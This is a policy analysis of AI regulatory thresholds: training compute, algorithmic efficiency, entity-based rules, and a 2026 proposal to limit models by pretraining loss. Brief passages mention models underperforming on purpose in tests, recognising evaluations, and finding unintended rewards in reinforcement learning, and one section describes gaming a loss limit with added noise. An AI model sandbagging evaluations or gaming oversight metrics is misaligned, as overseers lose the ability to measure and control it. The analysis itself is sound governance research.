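| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^19 |

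The gain in the last row can't last a full three years. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would complete 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 33 hours, and nobody has trained anything like GPT-4 with so little compute. A gain of that size might still be possible for a few months after a new capability appears, while other companies copy the leader.

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, while those based on the model trained with the least compute at each level of performance also include the effects of reasoning training, tuning for the tests, and help from larger models. For example, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute a major developer needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10^21 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter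 model and training the result to imitate the original, which had taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. Nvidia had other uses for the original, so counting all of its compute toward Minitron would be unfair, but leaving it out makes the reduction look much larger than it was.

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress, because the gain from better methods can depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods at different scales. At a tiny scale of about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it extrapolated a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of the larger gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from following DeepMind's advice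 to use more text. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical new method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, companies with the most compute gain the most from them, and a regulator can't use results from small experiments to decide how quickly to lower a compute threshold.

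### Epoch AI's three problems

A regulator could correct for steady progress in pretraining by changing the threshold on a schedule. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that newer training methods create three problems that a schedule wouldn't solve.

Some training operations add far more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, and Epoch AI guessed that this took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

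GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o1 scored 2.28 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which gives an idea of how much that training helped. Based on their average relationship between compute and capability, a developer would need about 21 times as much ordinary training compute for the same gain. The estimate ranges from 13 to 70 times depending on which of Meta's model families is used.

The European rules count the extra operations, but this hardly helps. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10 percent on reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If the model gained as much as o1 did, it would perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP without reasoning training. The comparison is rough, because o1 also used more compute for each answer and probably improved most in mathematics and science.

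Heim and Koessler suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements after pretraining. The central estimate for o1 would have exceeded that margin within months of their paper. The effect may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI reported that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster growth has to slow once the two amounts are about equal.

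The count also leaves out some compute, such as that used to train the larger model in distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute used to train that model. Biden's order also left out the compute used to generate artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the amount used for pretraining.

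If a law added the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, every small model distilled from one trained with 10^26 FLOP would be above the threshold, including many that could do little harm. Counting only a share would be fairer, but nobody knows how much of the larger model's ability passes to the smaller one for each operation.

The remaining problem Epoch AI raises is that users can make a finished model more capable without training it, by giving it a web browser, a programming environment or more time to think. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP to write an answer of 500 tokens. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 5 × 10^15 FLOP, and making 100 such attempts so that a program can choose the best takes 5 × 10^17, which is 10,000 times as much as the short answer. The training compute is the same in all three cases. Hooker had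 warned about this in 2024, adding that a user could put sensitive biological data into a long prompt.

Epoch AI still thought that compute could help regulators decide which models to examine, because the most advanced capabilities would probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on it.

### Missed models and needless checks

A training-compute threshold can err by missing a dangerous model or by selecting a harmless one. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also selects more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite.

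Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 of those above 10^26. Suppose that ten models are dangerous by then, six of them above 10^26, three between the two thresholds and one below 10^25. These numbers are invented, but they show what moving the threshold would do:

| Threshold | Dangerous models selected | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models selected |
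|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 | 9 | 1 | 156 |
| 10^26 | 6 | 4 | 75 |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would exempt 81 harmless models but miss three more dangerous ones. That would be worthwhile only if missing one dangerous model did less harm than checking 27 harmless ones. A lower threshold is easy to justify when the law requires only a notification and some tests. If the law banned every model above the threshold, including harmless models would do far more harm. This is why Heim and Koessler want a measure as crude as training compute to trigger only light duties.

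Transformer's article argues that critics underestimate the cost of having no filter. Without one, a law that relied on dangerous-capability tests would require them for every new model, which large companies could afford but many start-ups couldn't. The Open LLM Leaderboard alone listed more than 4,000 models, though many were modified versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on the leaderboard to 211 base models, so testing only the base models would save much of the work but could miss a dangerous modification.

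### Raising or lowering the threshold

As time passes, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that resemble older ones already known to be safe, because developers train more models above it. It also misses a growing number of capable models, because better methods let developers build them with less compute. Moving the threshold can correct only one of these errors at a time, and the right direction depends on the law's purpose.

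A threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears should rise with the largest training runs. Transformer's article recommends doing this by testing every model above the threshold and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute was the main influence on the best scores gives this approach some support. But o1-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 shows that a new ability can appear first in a model that isn't the largest.

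To control every model with a certain ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training at that level costs about $260,000, which many universities and small companies could pay. The regulator would have far more models to oversee, and a mistaken estimate of g could leave the threshold much too high or too low.

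Heim and Koessler favour regular reviews over an automatic rule, because society may also become better at dealing with a given capability. For example, software companies might use AI to repair flaws as quickly as criminals use it to find them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also recommends giving regulators the power to change thresholds quickly. But quick changes make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists more opportunities.

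Another option is to use effective compute, which adjusts each model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years after the reference date would count as 9 × 10^24 if methods had improved threefold a year, and as 3.6 × 10^25 if they had improved sixfold. Both rates are within the range of serious estimates, but only the second puts the model above the European threshold. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute until researchers agree on how to measure it.

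### Testing capabilities

Testing what a model can do measures its dangerous abilities more directly than counting the operations used to train it. A test can show that a model can find and exploit a software flaw, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools. A developer could also tune a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping the ability. Heim and Koessler add that a model might underperform on purpose, and that regulators may lack the expertise to check a company's results.

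*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects capability tests as the main threshold because they can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. This is a fair objection to relying on tests alone. Compute can't reveal unknown dangers either, but a compute threshold can make a developer take precautions with an unusually large model before anyone knows what to look for. Heim and Koessler propose using compute to choose which models to test, and the tests to choose the safeguards. The regulator would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold unless it had some other reason to test it.

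### Thresholds relative to other models

Hooker's main proposal is a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on a risk index and examine the top 5 to 10 percent, grouping general models separately from specialised ones, such as those for biology. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of the median income and so rises as people earn more. Regulators would always have current models to examine and could plan their staffing.

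The result would depend heavily on which models the ranking included. Five percent of 4,000 models is 200, more than Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A company could push its main product out of the top group by releasing many small models. Every developer, including the small ones that a fixed threshold exempts, would have to report enough for the regulator to calculate the ranking. The regulator would also examine the same share of models each year, however many were dangerous.

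A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, like the moving one in Kumar and Manning's forecast, would avoid the problem of small models, since adding them wouldn't change the largest run. But a company could raise the threshold for everyone by training one enormous model. A high rank also wouldn't show that a model was dangerous, which is the same weakness as in the proposal to tie export limits to the list of the 500 fastest computers.

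### Regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of individual models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. Epoch AI also lists regulating organisations as an option, because it would avoid arguments over which operations count as training.

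A test based on a company's spending deals well with distillation and reasoning training. A company that trained a huge model for internal use and sold only a small copy would have the same duties as one that sold the original. Those duties could also cover how the company protects its models from theft and what it does with them before release. DeepSeek's V3 stayed well below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the company had an estimated $1.6 billion worth of servers. A spending test might therefore have covered DeepSeek, although an American or European regulator would still have had trouble enforcing it against a Chinese company.

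Spending also has weaknesses as a proxy. A carmaker might spend billions on driving software that poses none of the risks the law is meant to address. A small company could download a powerful model, remove its safeguards cheaply and remain exempt. Companies could also divide their research among subsidiaries or partners, so the law would need rules for adding up their spending. Once a company was covered, the regulator would still have to choose which of its models to examine first, and it could use training compute to make that choice.

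## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers limit themselves by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, instead of by training compute. He also published OpenAI's own figures.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, linked the proposal to two recent events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because Anthropic was using AI to automate the work. METR thought the true speed-up could be from 30 percent to threefold. Then a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some researchers feared that AI would soon improve itself faster than people could supervise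 it. They wanted the leading companies to slow down together, but had no agreed way to define or enforce a slowdown.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, it measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table shows the main figures, with the perplexity and number of bits each implies.

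| Model or range | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

The last column is included because Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task. A program that stores text can use shorter codes for tokens the model rated more probable. The ideal code for a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up 1.43 million bits using GPT-3.5's predictions, and 23 percent less using those of the model with a loss of 0.76.

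Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. On this view, a model can't reliably predict the last line of a calculation without learning something about how to do it. As its predictions improve, the model therefore picks up abilities nobody set out to teach it.

However, an average can hide much of this. Suppose that 10 tokens in every 1,000 depend on difficult reasoning. If a model raises the probability it gives to each of those tokens from 10 to 50 percent, its average loss falls by only 0.016. A model could achieve the same reduction by learning the programmers' spacing and naming habits well enough to raise the probability of each of the other 990 tokens by 1.6 percent.

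No one can also predict which ability will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart each ability would fall. Pachocki got his range of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress. He wrote that he didn't know what the new abilities would be, and that developers might not be testing for them yet.

### The proposed limits

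Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quoted the central passage of Pachocki's post. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit.

Pachocki gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of misconduct. He expected the main methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

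A loss limit would handle improvements in training methods better than a compute threshold does. If a new method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the usual compute, the compute threshold may miss the model, but the loss limit still applies, whether people or AI systems found the method. Loss also falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can see the limit approaching and stop.

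But a loss limit would be harder for outsiders to check, because a company that rents out chips can't see a customer's loss.

Sam Altman called OpenAI's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought perplexity was a natural measure to track and set limits on.

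On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay supporting limits. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief pointed out that neither OpenAI essay provided for outside checks.

### The faster fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from 4 to 10 depending on how METR fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

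Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take a little over three years at the slower rate and between five and six months at the faster rate.

The line for the years before 2026 hides a sudden fall in loss followed by a long pause. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, an improvement that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. OpenAI then made little progress on this measure for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase noted that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model, whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's.

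gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offered an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes its pretraining and then applies a backlog of improvements, with more chips than before, would show a steep fall even if research itself had not sped up. gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have included it.

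Anthropic's data suggest that problems at OpenAI only partly explain the faster fall in loss in 2026. Techkoll reported that when Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, which partly explains why the change there was smaller.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, so the fall in loss might exaggerate the models' general progress. OpenAI also admitted that its test set was small. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) accepted the data as evidence of real progress but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Dates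 alone can't show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

### One text, two tokenizers

Because loss per token depends on the tokenizer, a change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. If a model's total loss on a file of code is 1,170 and its tokenizer splits the file into 1,300 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token, which makes the model look like GPT-4. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,700 tokens, the same total loss is 0.69 per token, in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although the model predicts the file no better.

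Companies use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim wrote that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison of losses would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy.

Developers can easily compare losses across tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. If a 5,200-byte file has a total loss of 1,170 with each of two tokenizers, the loss is 1,170 ÷ 5,200 = 0.225 per byte with both.

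OpenAI has also changed its own tokenizer. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. GPT-4o introduced a larger vocabulary, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentioned a concern that OpenAI's chart might not correct for that change.

A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, so the loss per token is higher. If GPT-4o's tokenizer cut the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have had a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate progress after GPT-4 and overstate the later acceleration. This effect could produce the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

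Even when measured per byte, loss depends on how predictable the test text is. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so a loss of 0.225 per byte at one company could represent much better prediction than the same figure at the other. Loss also depends on the amount of context, because a model that can see the rest of a program predicts the next line better than one that sees only the last few lines.

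A common test would need text that no developer had trained on. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* did this for models that anyone can download, using web pages, code and other material that appeared after all the models' training data ended. A regulator could do the same, but would need new text for each generation of models and would have to check that it was about as hard as the old text.

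### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, was the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, which made loss central to planning language models. He replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an "excellent research tool". But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

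GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, according to The Rupture Brief. The whole difference arose after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 16.6 points a year for the best models. If Anthropic's scale is similar, o1's later training added nearly a year's progress. In other data from Kaplan, three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but rising capability scores, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score.

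Pachocki had acknowledged part of this problem in his post. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he noted that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's measured loss, though such reasoning clearly helps models solve problems.

A developer could game the measure very simply. Suppose its model has a loss of 0.65 and the lowest permitted loss is 0.70. The developer could mix 7 percent random noise into the model's probabilities. The correct tokens would then keep about 93 percent of their former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, to a permitted 0.72. The noise wouldn't change which token was most likely, so a program that always picked the most likely token would write the same answers as before.

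An inspector who could examine the model would notice anything so crude. It would be harder to object to a developer who stopped pretraining just short of the limit and moved some of the text to a later stage that the rule didn't cover. Davidmanheim still thought pretraining loss was harder to game than most alternatives. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on his post, thought developers could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter.

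Kaplan worries that developers who can't improve pretraining will instead scale up reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. He warned that relying on it "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can find ways of earning them that its developers didn't intend. By this argument, the limit could lead developers to build models that are harder to understand, even though it is meant to give people time to understand AI.

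### How much a loss limit could slow progress

Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model before post-training, corrected it for the tokenizer, and fitted this equation:

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

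The score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. The estimate of c was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of the progress would have happened without any fall in loss. The result was almost the same when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's test.

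If the leading closed models behave the same way, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would probably move researchers and chips into post-training, so the slowdown could be smaller. The estimate is also fairly uncertain because newer models tended to have both lower loss and better post-training, and 19 models is a small sample for separating their effects. Ivanov pointed out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and doubted that the result would necessarily apply to closed models under a limit.

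### Measures to use alongside loss

Since Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, a capability index is an obvious candidate. It covers everything a developer does to a model, including post-training. But when OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's Capability Index began rising faster.

On 5 December METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which Techkoll reported. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. While OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, its models could have kept improving by making better use of long reasoning. When pretraining improved again, the source of progress would have changed without the index rising any faster. The researchers made the suggestion in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

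An index can also mislead by combining several companies' histories into a single line. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series of posts that began in 2024, separated the Epoch Capabilities Index by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone who looked only at the best score on each date might think the whole industry had sped up twice.

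A limit based on an index would also depend on which tests its managers included, and they would have to keep adding new ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2. In those tasks, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions.

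The MMLU test, for example, can no longer separate the best models. The top score rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent.

Another option is to measure the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR's time horizon is how long people need for software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An hour is much easier to understand than a point on an index, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes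 to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, and has to use a rough estimate where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible changes to these times altered the speed at which horizons double by less than 10 percent, but could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours might really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. That error is acceptable for forecasting how fast AI is improving, but a legal limit depends on the exact horizon.

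Time horizons from standard tests can also differ greatly from those in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from Epoch AI's index with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concluded that the forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. The figures may instead describe different kinds of work, since test tasks usually have clear instructions and a reliable way to check the answer. An agreement that mentioned "week-long tasks" would have to specify whether these were test tasks or ordinary work.

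METR's own report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The problem with human completion times gets worse as tasks get longer. To time a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of them would fail to complete it.

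Developers could instead try to forecast test scores before training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores directly from the training budget and found this worked better than predicting loss first and inferring scores from it. The method assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. It also needs an existing test, so it can't replace loss as a warning of the unknown abilities that worried Pachocki.

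### No agreed number

Some critics thought limiting models by what they can do was the wrong approach. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on compute or delays before companies deploy new models. Under a loss limit, he argued, researchers would keep discovering better methods, and anyone who stole them could quickly undo the slowdown. Davidmanheim wanted companies to stop all training until they had agreed on rules.

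Kaplan proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would at least let someone other than the developer measure the loss. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point." By then nobody had set the loss at which developers would have to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still measuring loss on different code.
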